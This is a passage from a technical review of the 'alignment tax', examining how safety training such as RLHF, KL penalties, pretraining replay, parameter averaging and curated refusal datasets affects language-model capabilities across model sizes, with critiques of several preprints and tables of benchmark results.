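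Squaring the projection hides this difference. A capability at 60 degrees to the safety direction has a cosine of 0.5, and one at 120 degrees has a cosine of −0.5, so τ is 0.25 for both. If training uses the whole budget B to move straight along the safety direction, the first capability rises by 0.5B and the second falls by 0.5B. The same tax rate can therefore mean a gain or an equal loss, and researchers would need the unsquared projection to predict which one a model will show.

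The missing sign also matters for small models. If unrelated capabilities point in random directions, about half will point partly towards safety and half partly away from it. Safety training would then raise some scores and lower others, and the changes would mostly cancel in an average over many tests. A narrower model would show larger changes, typically B/32 for each capability at a width of 1,024 compared with about B/91 at 8,192, but its average score wouldn't necessarily fall. Random packing alone therefore doesn't explain why the average scores of Anthropic's small models fell after RLHF. Another cause would be needed, such as damage from larger movements, which the linear theory leaves out.

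In the worked example, the training method matters more than width. If training moves straight along the safety direction, the part of the movement inside the capability subspace has length B√τ. This is 0.298B at a width of 1,024 and 0.215B at 8,192, so making the model eight times wider shortens it by just over a quarter. A method that avoids the capability subspace reduces it to zero, even in the narrow model, and gives up less than 5% of the safety gain. These figures depend on the invented values of τ₀ and m′, and the method requires being able to find the capability directions.

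### A critical size in benchmark scores

Anthropic's results suggested a boundary somewhere near 10 billion parameters. Adil Amin, in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims to find a boundary for each model family, using public test scores from 63 base models in 16 families. The analysis compares HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, with TruthfulQA. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin calculates a "coupling":

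$$\gamma = \frac{\text{change in TruthfulQA}}{\text{change in HellaSwag}}$$

When HellaSwag scores improve with size and TruthfulQA scores get worse, the coupling is negative, which Amin calls the alignment tax. When both improve, the coupling is positive and the model family has reached the "alignment bonus". The coupling crosses zero at the critical size, which Amin estimates at 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Estimates for other families range from 0.12 billion for OPT, an older family from Meta, to 7 billion for Falcon.

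The critical size varies between model families. Amin argues that data, width and architecture all affect it, so "small" is the wrong variable. Two families, Phi and Qwen3, showed no negative coupling at any size tested, which Amin attributes to carefully selected training data.

The individual estimates are uncertain, however. The interval for Pythia's critical size extends past the family's largest model (12 billion parameters), so the critical size may be larger than any model in the family. The correlation between the two scores is −0.989 across all eight Pythia models, including those above the supposed critical size. It would be hard to get such a strong negative correlation if truthfulness had recovered much in those larger models. OPT's estimated critical size is about the size of its smallest model, and Falcon's estimate is based on only three models.

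A correlation close to −1 is also weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems. HellaSwag scores rise steadily with model size, and TruthfulQA scores in small models tend to fall as size increases. Any two quantities that trend steadily in opposite directions will be strongly anticorrelated, whether or not one affects the other.

In OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points from the 1B to the 7B model while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the coupling was exactly zero. Amin also used these scores to calibrate the boundary between the two regimes, so OLMo's position on that boundary can't provide the independent confirmation it is supposed to.

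The claim is also hard to refute. Amin writes that a family of at least five models spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, with no change of sign, would count against it. The five Qwen3 models in the study show no change of sign, and Amin concludes that the family's critical size must lie at or below the smallest of them. This is possible, since the smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any family that didn't fit.

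Amin's best evidence is that a set of equations fitted to smaller models' benchmark scores predicted the scores of three Llama 2 models with an average error of 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for a simpler curve. According to the preprint's text, the equations were fitted to Pythia alone, but a figure caption adds the first Llama family, a close relative of the models being predicted. Either way, predicting benchmark scores well doesn't show that safety training causes an alignment tax.

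### Does this measure the cost of safety training?

It probably doesn't. Base models have had no safety training, so no difference between them can be something that safety training took away.

TruthfulQA is also an unusual test because its questions are designed to draw false answers from larger models, which have learned more of the misconceptions that people write down. A model that gets better at imitating human text can therefore get worse at TruthfulQA without losing any skill. Amin's other comparisons fit this explanation. Every pairing with a negative trend involved TruthfulQA, while HellaSwag and the tests of science, common sense and academic knowledge improved together at nearly every size. The negative coupling may therefore reflect the design of TruthfulQA more than a conflict between capability and safety.

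Whether truthfulness rises or falls with model size depends on how researchers ask the questions. In a table of earlier findings, Canale lists one study in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful on TruthfulQA, and another in which larger models were more accurate when given a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A prompt can't change how much a network can store, so if it reverses the trend, the small models' advantage on this test probably has little to do with spare capacity.

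### What dividing by width does to the scores

Amin also argues that narrow models cause the negative coupling. To show this, Amin divides every score by the ratio of the model's width to 512, the width of the smallest Pythia model. After this division, the correlation in Pythia changes from −0.989 to +0.963 and becomes strongly positive in the four other families tested.

Invented scores show why this proves little:

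| Width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag after division | TruthfulQA after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 5,120 | 70 | 35 | 7 | 3.5 |

From the narrower model to the wider one, the original HellaSwag score rises and the TruthfulQA score falls. The wider model is ten times as wide, so its scores are divided by 10, which makes both appear to fall sharply. Two scores that stayed at 50 in both models would also appear to fall together, from 50 to 5. Test scores can't exceed 100, so a score above 10 can't rise enough to offset the division. Amin acknowledges that the division can create a false positive correlation, but still treats the result as support for a bottleneck in the model's output layer.

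The preprint also measures that bottleneck inside the models, by comparing the average internal representation of 16 reasoning prompts with that of 16 truthfulness prompts and scoring their similarity from −1 to 1. In Pythia-1B, the similarity fell from 0.725 to 0.639 when the representations passed through the ordinary output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. In the 410M and 2.8B models, the ordinary output layer increased the similarity. This measurement avoids the problem with division, but it is evidence of a bottleneck at only one model size, and similar representations don't necessarily produce truthful answers.

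The comparison between Qwen generations also uses internal similarity. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.025 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.830, which Amin presents as better data eliminating the tax. These scores measure something different from the benchmark coupling, although the preprint uses the same word for both. Qwen2.5 was also back at 0.830 by 3B. The two generations differ in much more than data selection, and Amin concedes that the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The result is consistent with the recipe having an effect at a fixed size, but it can't identify which part of the recipe was responsible or show that safety training became less harmful to capabilities.

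### How much training a model needs to become safer

Canale does apply the same corrective training to models of different sizes. The preprint defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and proposes that it follows a power law:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

N is the model's size or capability, a is a constant, and α is the exponent to be measured (B and α mean something different in Young's formulas). If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the resource. If α is 0.5, it needs about three times as much. Canale compares α with 1 because a developer's budget may grow in proportion to model size. In that case, safety's share of the budget shrinks as models grow if α is below 1 and rises if α is above 1.

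The resource can be the number of failures to fix, the amount of training needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it. Only the lost capability is the alignment tax. Canale's pilot experiment measured the amount of training needed.

The pilot used seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained each one separately to correct three kinds of behaviour: false answers on TruthfulQA, risky stated dispositions (such as accepting an offer to run a small country), and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed). Every question had two possible answers. Canale used the same training settings at every size and updated only a small set of added parameters. He measured the burden as the number of training examples a model needed to reach the target while its MMLU score stayed within two points of where it began.

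Processing one example takes computing in proportion to model size, so the exponent for compute is always the exponent for examples plus 1:

| Behaviour | Target rate | Exponent for examples | Exponent for compute | Interval for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% or less | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 5% or less | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 55% or less | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

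For truthfulness, the larger models needed so many fewer examples that total compute stayed roughly constant. For dispositions, the fitted law implies that the 72B model needed about 11 times as much compute as the 0.5B model, although it is 144 times larger. The interval for sycophancy includes 1, so Canale leaves that case undetermined. Two extra runs at 72B lowered the estimate to 0.83 but did not settle the question.

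A risk can grow with model size without becoming harder to correct. Before training, the smallest model agreed with the user's view 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but the largest didn't need proportionally more training examples. How often a model fails before training is therefore a poor guide to how much training it will need.

### Why the exponents may not carry over

Much of the result for truthfulness comes from differences in the models' error rates before training. The untrained 0.5B model gave false answers 53% of the time and the 72B model only 12%, so the largest model started close to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The 0.09 differs from −0.05 because this check used a slightly different stopping rule.) Larger models may still learn truthfulness more efficiently, but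 the advantage is much weaker than the original exponent implies. The result for dispositions hardly changed under the same check, since untrained models of all sizes gave risky answers at similar rates.

The exponents also seem to rise with size. When Canale left out the models below 3B, the estimate for truthfulness rose from −0.05 to 0.18 and the one for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71. This would be expected if the burden is a sum of several power laws. Suppose one part of a correction adds 10N^0.2 to the burden and another adds N. The total is 11 at N = 1, about 26 at N = 10, and about 125 at N = 100. The first tenfold increase in size gives an exponent of 0.37 and the next gives 0.68, because the faster-growing part makes up more of the total as N increases. A curve fitted to small models would therefore underestimate the burden in large ones.

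A second set of experiments, on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B, gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions. Both results replicated under the rule Canale had set in advance, but the dispositions result depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (interval 0.52 to 1.20), so the burden may have grown almost as fast as model size.

Each exponent applies to a particular risk, training method and test. A different way of correcting sycophancy could give a different exponent, and so could the same method with open-ended questions instead of two-choice ones. Adding the burdens of different risks may also overstate the training a developer needs to correct them together, because training against one risk can reduce another. In Canale's runs, training for truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and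 training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14.

The link to the alignment tax is indirect. If each training example did the same damage at every size, models that needed more examples would lose more capability. But the damage per example may depend on size. In Bai and colleagues' RLHF runs, small models seemed to lose more capability for a similar amount of change. If so, small models would both need more examples and lose more from each one. Canale's pilot can't test this because it didn't measure capability lost at a matched safety level.

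MMLU served only as a check, to reject any correction that lowered the score by more than two points. In the first run at each size, only the 0.5B model lost capability while it was being corrected. It met the target within the MMLU limit in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. This fits the idea that very small models have a higher alignment tax, although the check used only 500 questions, so two points amounted to ten answers. Training also differed between models. The added parameters made up nearly 2% of the smallest model and 0.3% of the largest, and a model that failed to reach the target kept training for longer. The 0.5B model's loss may therefore come partly from those extra updates.

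## How RLHF settings change the cost

Developers can't always use a larger model, because larger models cost more to run, but they can more easily change the RLHF settings. They can penalise drift from the starting model more heavily, mix pretraining text into the updates, or average the new parameters with the old ones after training. If such changes remove most of a small model's alignment tax, the tax can't depend on size alone.

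### One round of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI first fine-tuned each model on responses written by contractors, then trained it with RLHF.

Each round used a batch of 512 customer prompts. The training program subtracted the KL penalty from the reward model's score for each response, then made responses that scored higher than expected more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each round can move the probabilities.

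The penalty for a response y to a prompt x is

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π₀ is its starting point. Averaged over the model's own responses, this is β times the KL divergence. Suppose a response of 100 tokens scores 1.2, and training has made each token 5% more probable. The whole response is now about 130 times as probable as before, and the logarithm of that ratio is 4.9. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is about 0.1, which leaves a reward of 1.1. If β were 2, the penalty would be 9.8, and training would push the model away from a response that people like.

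### Why a stronger penalty limits alignment

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, give the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. A large β keeps these factors close to 1, so the model barely changes.

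Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, which are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1 and 0. The formula gives these results:

| β | Chance of the better response | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.65 |

From the first row to the second, the reward gain grows by a factor of about 4.6 and the divergence by about 22, which is close to the square-root relationship that Bai and colleagues found. The last step raises the reward less because the probability of the better response is already approaching 1. A strong penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which probably preserves most of its old skills, but also stops it from strongly favouring the better response.

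The penalty is also limited because it measures drift only on responses to the RLHF prompts. If those prompts contain little translation, the model could get worse at translating without increasing the penalty much.

This may be why raising β worked poorly for InstructGPT. On the 1.3B model, Ouyang and colleagues raised it to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on two reading tests still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Contractors' ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

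A weaker penalty doesn't always improve alignment. When Lin and colleagues applied PPO to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, lowering the penalty coefficient β raised the final reward only until β reached about 0.05. Below that value, training collapsed before reaching its best reward.

### Adding pretraining text to the updates

Ouyang and colleagues had more success with a method they called PPO-ptx, which trains the model on ordinary pretraining text during RLHF. This adds a second term to the objective:

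$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The text z comes from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the new term rewards the model for still predicting it well. The coefficient γ sets the term's weight. On the 1.3B model, values of 20 or more restored the two reading scores, and the researchers used 27.8 for every model size. They included eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time.

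The table shows how many points each model lost relative to GPT-3 of the same size when the prompts included solved examples. A negative number means the model scored higher than GPT-3. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension, and DROP also requires some arithmetic.

| Test | 1.3B PPO | 1.3B PPO-ptx | 6B PPO | 6B PPO-ptx | 175B PPO | 175B PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 10.0 | −1.5 | 17.8 | −0.2 |
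| DROP | 3.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −1.7 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| QuAC | 4.2 | −3.4 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 9.4 | −1.6 |

Under plain PPO, the largest model lost the most on all five tests, and the 6B model lost the least. The same is true when the losses are expressed as percentages of GPT-3's scores, so the 175B model's higher starting scores don't explain the pattern. This conflicts with the result of Bai and colleagues, who used no pretraining text and found a tax only in their smaller models.

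The comparison between sizes is fairly clean in one respect, because Ouyang and colleagues trained every model against the same 6B reward model, with the same β and γ and the same number of responses. But they tuned the learning rate separately for each size and could try only two rates at 175B. They also didn't bring the models to the same level of alignment, so the largest model may have lost more partly because it changed more. And "alignment" mostly meant helpfulness, which the contractors put ahead of harmlessness when they judged responses for training.

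### What the pretraining text did not fix

Without solved examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx helped the two smaller models much less. On SQuADv2, plain PPO lowered the 1.3B model's score by 6.6 points, the 6B model's by 11.2 and the 175B model's by 20.6. With PPO-ptx, the losses were 6.5, 11.4 and 4.5, so only the largest model clearly benefited. On DROP, PPO-ptx recovered about 15% of the 175B model's loss and none of the smaller models' losses.

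The small models evidently kept much of their reading skill, since they did well after seeing some examples. Some of the remaining loss may come from the style of their answers. Both tests measure how closely the words of an answer match a reference answer, so a correct but wordier reply can score lower.

PPO-ptx also undid some of the alignment, especially in the smallest model. Plain PPO had greatly increased the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative:

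| Model | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19% | 52% | 29% | 28% |
| 6B | 19% | 57% | 46% | 72% |
| 175B | 25% | 75% | 69% | 87% |

Training again on pretraining text may bring back some of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. It is less clear why the smallest model lost the most. The pattern across sizes also depends on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues tried two other prompts, the larger models' results were erratic, but the 1.3B model again lost most of its gain.

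Adding pretraining text barely changed contractors' overall preferences. A developer who looked only at those preferences would conclude that PPO-ptx had removed most of the tax with no downside, and would miss that the small model had become less truthful.

The number of updates also matters. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model with PPO-ptx for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them. They found no benefit from the longer run.

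### How much old text does a model need?

Training on old data to prevent forgetting is called replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied it across model sizes more systematically than the InstructGPT team did. They pretrained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and computer code, with pretraining text making up 0 to 5% of the mixture. This took 1,500 fine-tuning runs.

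Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting by the rise in pretraining loss, which shows how much worse a model has become at predicting web text. Without replay, forgetting was most severe in small models that had a lot of new text to learn. Some lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. The researchers suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between old and new text, while larger ones have room for both.

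Replaying just 1% of pretraining text prevented most of the forgetting, with almost no effect on how well the models learned the new text. In one run, this came to only about 600,000 tokens. The researchers fitted this law:

$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of new text, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text (β is not the KL coefficient here). Since p appears only as a multiplier of N, replay has the same effect in this law as enlarging the model. For scientific papers, B is 544, so replaying 1% protects old knowledge as much as making the model about 6.4 times larger (1 + 544 × 0.01).

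With the fitted constants for scientific papers and 30 million tokens of new text, the law gives these rises in loss:

| Share of pretraining text | 41M model | 1.27B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Replay narrows the gap between the two sizes by about three-quarters. If the losses are compared as differences, this is the same kind of interaction as in the invented example of recipes A and B. The law can't show whether there is also an interaction in ratios, because its form makes replay shrink the size-dependent part of the loss by the same factor in every model.

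The constant E, about 0.06 here, remains even if a developer trains only on pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit. So part of the alignment tax doesn't depend on what the new text contains.

The benefit of replay depends on the new text. Under the fitted laws, 1% replay cuts the size-dependent part of forgetting by about half when the new text is Wikipedia, and by about 96% when it is a collection of mathematics problems that differs greatly from web text. Replay might also help a lot with safety examples if they differ greatly from web text, but these experiments involved neither safety data nor RLHF, and all the models were small by current standards.

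A low pretraining loss doesn't guarantee that every skill survives. Lin and colleagues tried replay in RLHF on OpenLLaMA-3B, using up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay did better than parameter averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that even this much text covered too little of the pretraining data to protect every skill. Bethune and colleagues' measure averages over all kinds of web text, so it could miss the loss of a skill that rarely appears in that text.

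General training data isn't necessarily a substitute for the original text. *CapTrack* (2026) compares models trained on legal data with models trained on Tulu 3, a large general collection of instructions and preferences, using the same models and training settings. The general data slightly increased forgetting in mathematics and reasoning, but made the models more robust to changes in the form of the prompt. Neither dataset was consistently better at preventing forgetting.

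### Averaging old and new parameters

Many developers can't use replay because they don't have the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues found a simpler method that needs only the models from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

θ₀ stands for the parameters before RLHF and θ for those after. If RLHF moved one parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, an α of 0.2 gives 0.52. Averaging applies the same calculation to every parameter and takes no further training.

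It isn't obvious that averaging the old and new models should work better than stopping RLHF early. One reason it might is that a small move away from either model can do little harm. Suppose the loss of skill grows with the square of the distance from the old model, and the shortfall in reward grows with the square of the distance from the new one. Halfway between them, the averaged model would have 75% of the reward gain and only 25% of the skill loss. Real models may not follow these curves exactly, but any pair of curves with roughly this shape favors a compromise.

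Lin and colleagues offer another explanation. The two models may use partly different features to do similar things, and an averaged model can draw on both sets, so the features are less likely to all fail together. They proved a version of this for a simplified classifier. Averaging works best where the old and new tasks share features. They expected to find such features in a transformer's early layers, since better representations of words should help with any task. When they averaged only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers, both reward and test scores improved.

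In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues used a form of RLHF called rejection sampling. The model generated 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one the reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading scores fell steadily, while common sense scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers compared model averaging with early stopping, penalties on parameter changes, LoRA and distillation from the original model. All of these reduced the tax but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. In separate PPO runs, averaging also did better than a stronger KL penalty.

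### A different average for each part of the network

Since averaging the early layers had helped most, Lin and colleagues used a different α for each third of the network. With an average α of 0.2, for example, the early, middle and late layers might get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They chose the three values that made the averaged model most likely to write responses that had earned the RLHF model a high reward. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the extra values made it possible to increase reward while weakening other skills.

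They tested this version on two models with about seven billion parameters each, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline:

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| After averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
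| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose, but only by 0.1 to 1.5 points. Lin and colleagues don't include scores from before preference training in this comparison, so we can't tell from it what share of the tax the averaging removed. They acknowledge that some of the tax remains.

They recommend an α of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, this keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made, so it is surprising that alignment didn't suffer. In the example with squared distances, keeping a fifth of the change would preserve only 36% of the reward gain. Developers would be wise to test several values on their own models, which takes little compute because they can do it after training.

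### Merging at other stages of training

Averaging is the simplest form of model merging, which combines the parameters of two or more models. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) describes a method that merges throughout RLHF instead of at the end. At each step, the method combines the RLHF update with the changes made by supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, this raised reward more and reduced the tax more than averaging after training.

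Merging may also help with other side effects of alignment. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes 2025 work in which averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version improved both alignment and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

Merging looks less effective across whole training pipelines. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* concludes that it "does not reliably mitigate forgetting". The paper uses a stricter measure than most studies. It counts each question that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, with a correction for guessing. If a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others, its average score stays the same, but this measure records ten losses. Some of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues may therefore come from the difference in measures.

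The same study found that instruction tuning caused less forgetting in larger models in both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Model size can therefore still matter in modern training, even though InstructGPT's largest model lost the most under plain PPO.

### How much of the cost these settings remove

InstructGPT offers the best estimate for a fixed model size, because Ouyang and colleagues trained each of three sizes with and without pretraining text. At all three sizes, when the prompts included examples, adding the text recovered 60–77% of the loss on DROP and translation, and at least 95% on the other three tests. Without examples, it recovered 53–69% of the loss on translation, but little or none on DROP.

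On SQuADv2 with examples, training method mattered more than model size. Adding pretraining text raised scores by 10.2 points at 1.3B, 11.4 at 6B and 18.0 at 175B, while the largest difference between any two sizes under plain PPO was 7.8 points. A 1.3B model can therefore avoid most of a large measured tax without being made larger. But it lost most of its improvement in truthfulness as a result, while the 175B model kept nearly all of its improvement under the standard prompt. Small models may still face a harder trade-off between skill and alignment, even when a change of settings makes their alignment tax look small.

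## How the choice of safety examples changes the cost

Unlike RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on safety examples normally has no KL penalty and trains the model to reproduce text that someone else wrote, so the alignment tax may depend heavily on that text. Most of the recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which need to write out long reasoning to score well.

### What a model learns from a refusal

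For a request x and an example response y, supervised fine-tuning minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log f_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

f is the probability the model assigns to token y_t, given the request and the earlier tokens. The sum covers every token, including those that have nothing to do with refusing, so a model trained on refusals also learns their wording, tone and length.

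Training pushes hardest on tokens that the model was unlikely to write. The model gives each possible token a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities. If the example's next token has probability p, the push on its raw score has size 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for a probability of 0.01. An example in an unfamiliar style therefore pushes on many words, while one in the model's own style pushes mainly where the model would otherwise have complied. The difference between the training examples and the model's own writing is called the distribution gap.

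These changes can spread to other tasks because the same parameters produce all of the model's writing. If every safety example contains only one sentence of thought before the refusal, the model may learn to refuse harmful requests, but it may also learn to think for only one sentence before answering a hard mathematics problem.

### Four sets of safety examples

Much of this research uses four datasets, which differ mainly in the reasoning that comes before the answer. In DirectRefusal, from *Safety Tax*, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a polite refusal.

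Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, used long reasoning instead. They took 50,000 requests, half of them harmful, and had R1-70B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1, write five responses to each. They kept a request only if a safety classifier judged all five responses safe, which left 40,000 examples.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started from about 41,000 harmful requests. They gave R1 each request with the safety policy that applied to it, so that its reasoning would refer to the rules. GPT-4o then scored every response out of ten for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of topics and sources.

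*R1-ACT* (Kim et al., 2025) uses 1,000 examples with a fixed structure. The reasoning restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and then either works on it or stops. Of the examples, 900 are harmful requests with no answer after the reasoning, and the other 100 are harmless requests with full answers. R1-ACT examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain.

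### Short refusals and long reasoning

*Safety Tax* compares DirectRefusal with 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on each dataset. They tested it on GPQA, the MATH500 mathematics problems and the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions. The last column shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 1,000 harmful prompts.

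| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's score by 31 points, more than the 23 that reasoning training had added. Training on SafeChain lowered it by only 7 points but left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did.

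The researchers repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models made from the same 32B chat model. The three models had equal parameter counts and received the same safety data, but they lost different amounts on GPQA:

| Reasoning model | Points lost, DirectRefusal | Points lost, SafeChain | Harmful answers before SafeChain | Harmful answers after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 23.2 | 7.1 | 60.4% | 30.8% |
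| DeepSeek-32B | 15.2 | 1.0 | 50.7% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 14.6 | 8.1 | 29.5% | 30.5% |

LIMO lost eight points after training on SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek-32B lost only one point, or two questions out of 198. The researchers guessed that it lost little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, which made the examples more like its own writing. But DeepSeek-32B also gained little safety, which could explain the small loss just as well.

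### Comparing examples at similar safety

Jiang and colleagues trained R1-7B, another of DeepSeek's smaller models, on SafeChain and, separately, on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, so only the responses differed. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, R1-7B's score fell from 39.3% to 14.5% with the GPT-3.5 answers and was 39.6% with SafeChain. Here too, the more damaging data improved safety more, with 95% of the model's StrongREJECT responses safe after training on the GPT-3.5 answers, compared with 53% after SafeChain.

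In and colleagues compared two models with more closely matched safety levels. They trained one version of R1-7B on plain refusals and another on refusals with their structured reasoning. The first carried out 3.3% of harmful requests and the second 4.1%, compared with 79% before training. Plain refusals lowered the average reasoning score from 72.6 to 55.8, while the structured ones lowered it only to 69.8. The added reasoning therefore preserved 14 points at almost the same level of safety.

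Training on the same plain refusals lowered R1-8B's score by only 4 points, compared with 17 for R1-7B. The two models are almost the same size, so the difference probably has more to do with their base models (Llama for R1-8B, Qwen for R1-7B) than with parameter count.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar writing causes the damage, it might help to have the model put the examples in its own words before training on them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to restate the reasoning from each example, and then the answer.

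In some rewrites the model kept writing without stopping, so the researchers rejected any longer than 5,000 tokens. In others it commented on the rewriting task instead of doing it, so they also rejected rewrites containing words such as "rephrase" and "rewritten". They replaced each rejected rewrite with the original text.

They then trained s1.1-7B on the original and rewritten versions of three datasets. Before safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. The reasoning score is an average over GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

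| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Replacing DirectRefusal with STAR-1 reduced the loss in reasoning by 22 points, and rewriting DirectRefusal reduced it by 30, with only small changes in safety. Model size can't explain these differences because it is the same throughout the table. Rewriting removed only part of the alignment tax, since the rewritten examples still lowered reasoning by 9 to 16 points.

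The safety scores look less well matched on BeaverTails, a fourth safety test that the average leaves out. The model gave harmful answers on 40% of its questions after training on R1-ACT, with or without rewriting, but on only 1.2% after training on the original DirectRefusal.

### Does the distribution gap cause the loss?

Xie and colleagues looked for a link between the gap and the loss in two experiments with DirectRefusal. In the first, they trained on increasingly large samples of the original examples, starting from 100, and reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they kept the total at 600 examples and rewrote a growing share of them. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

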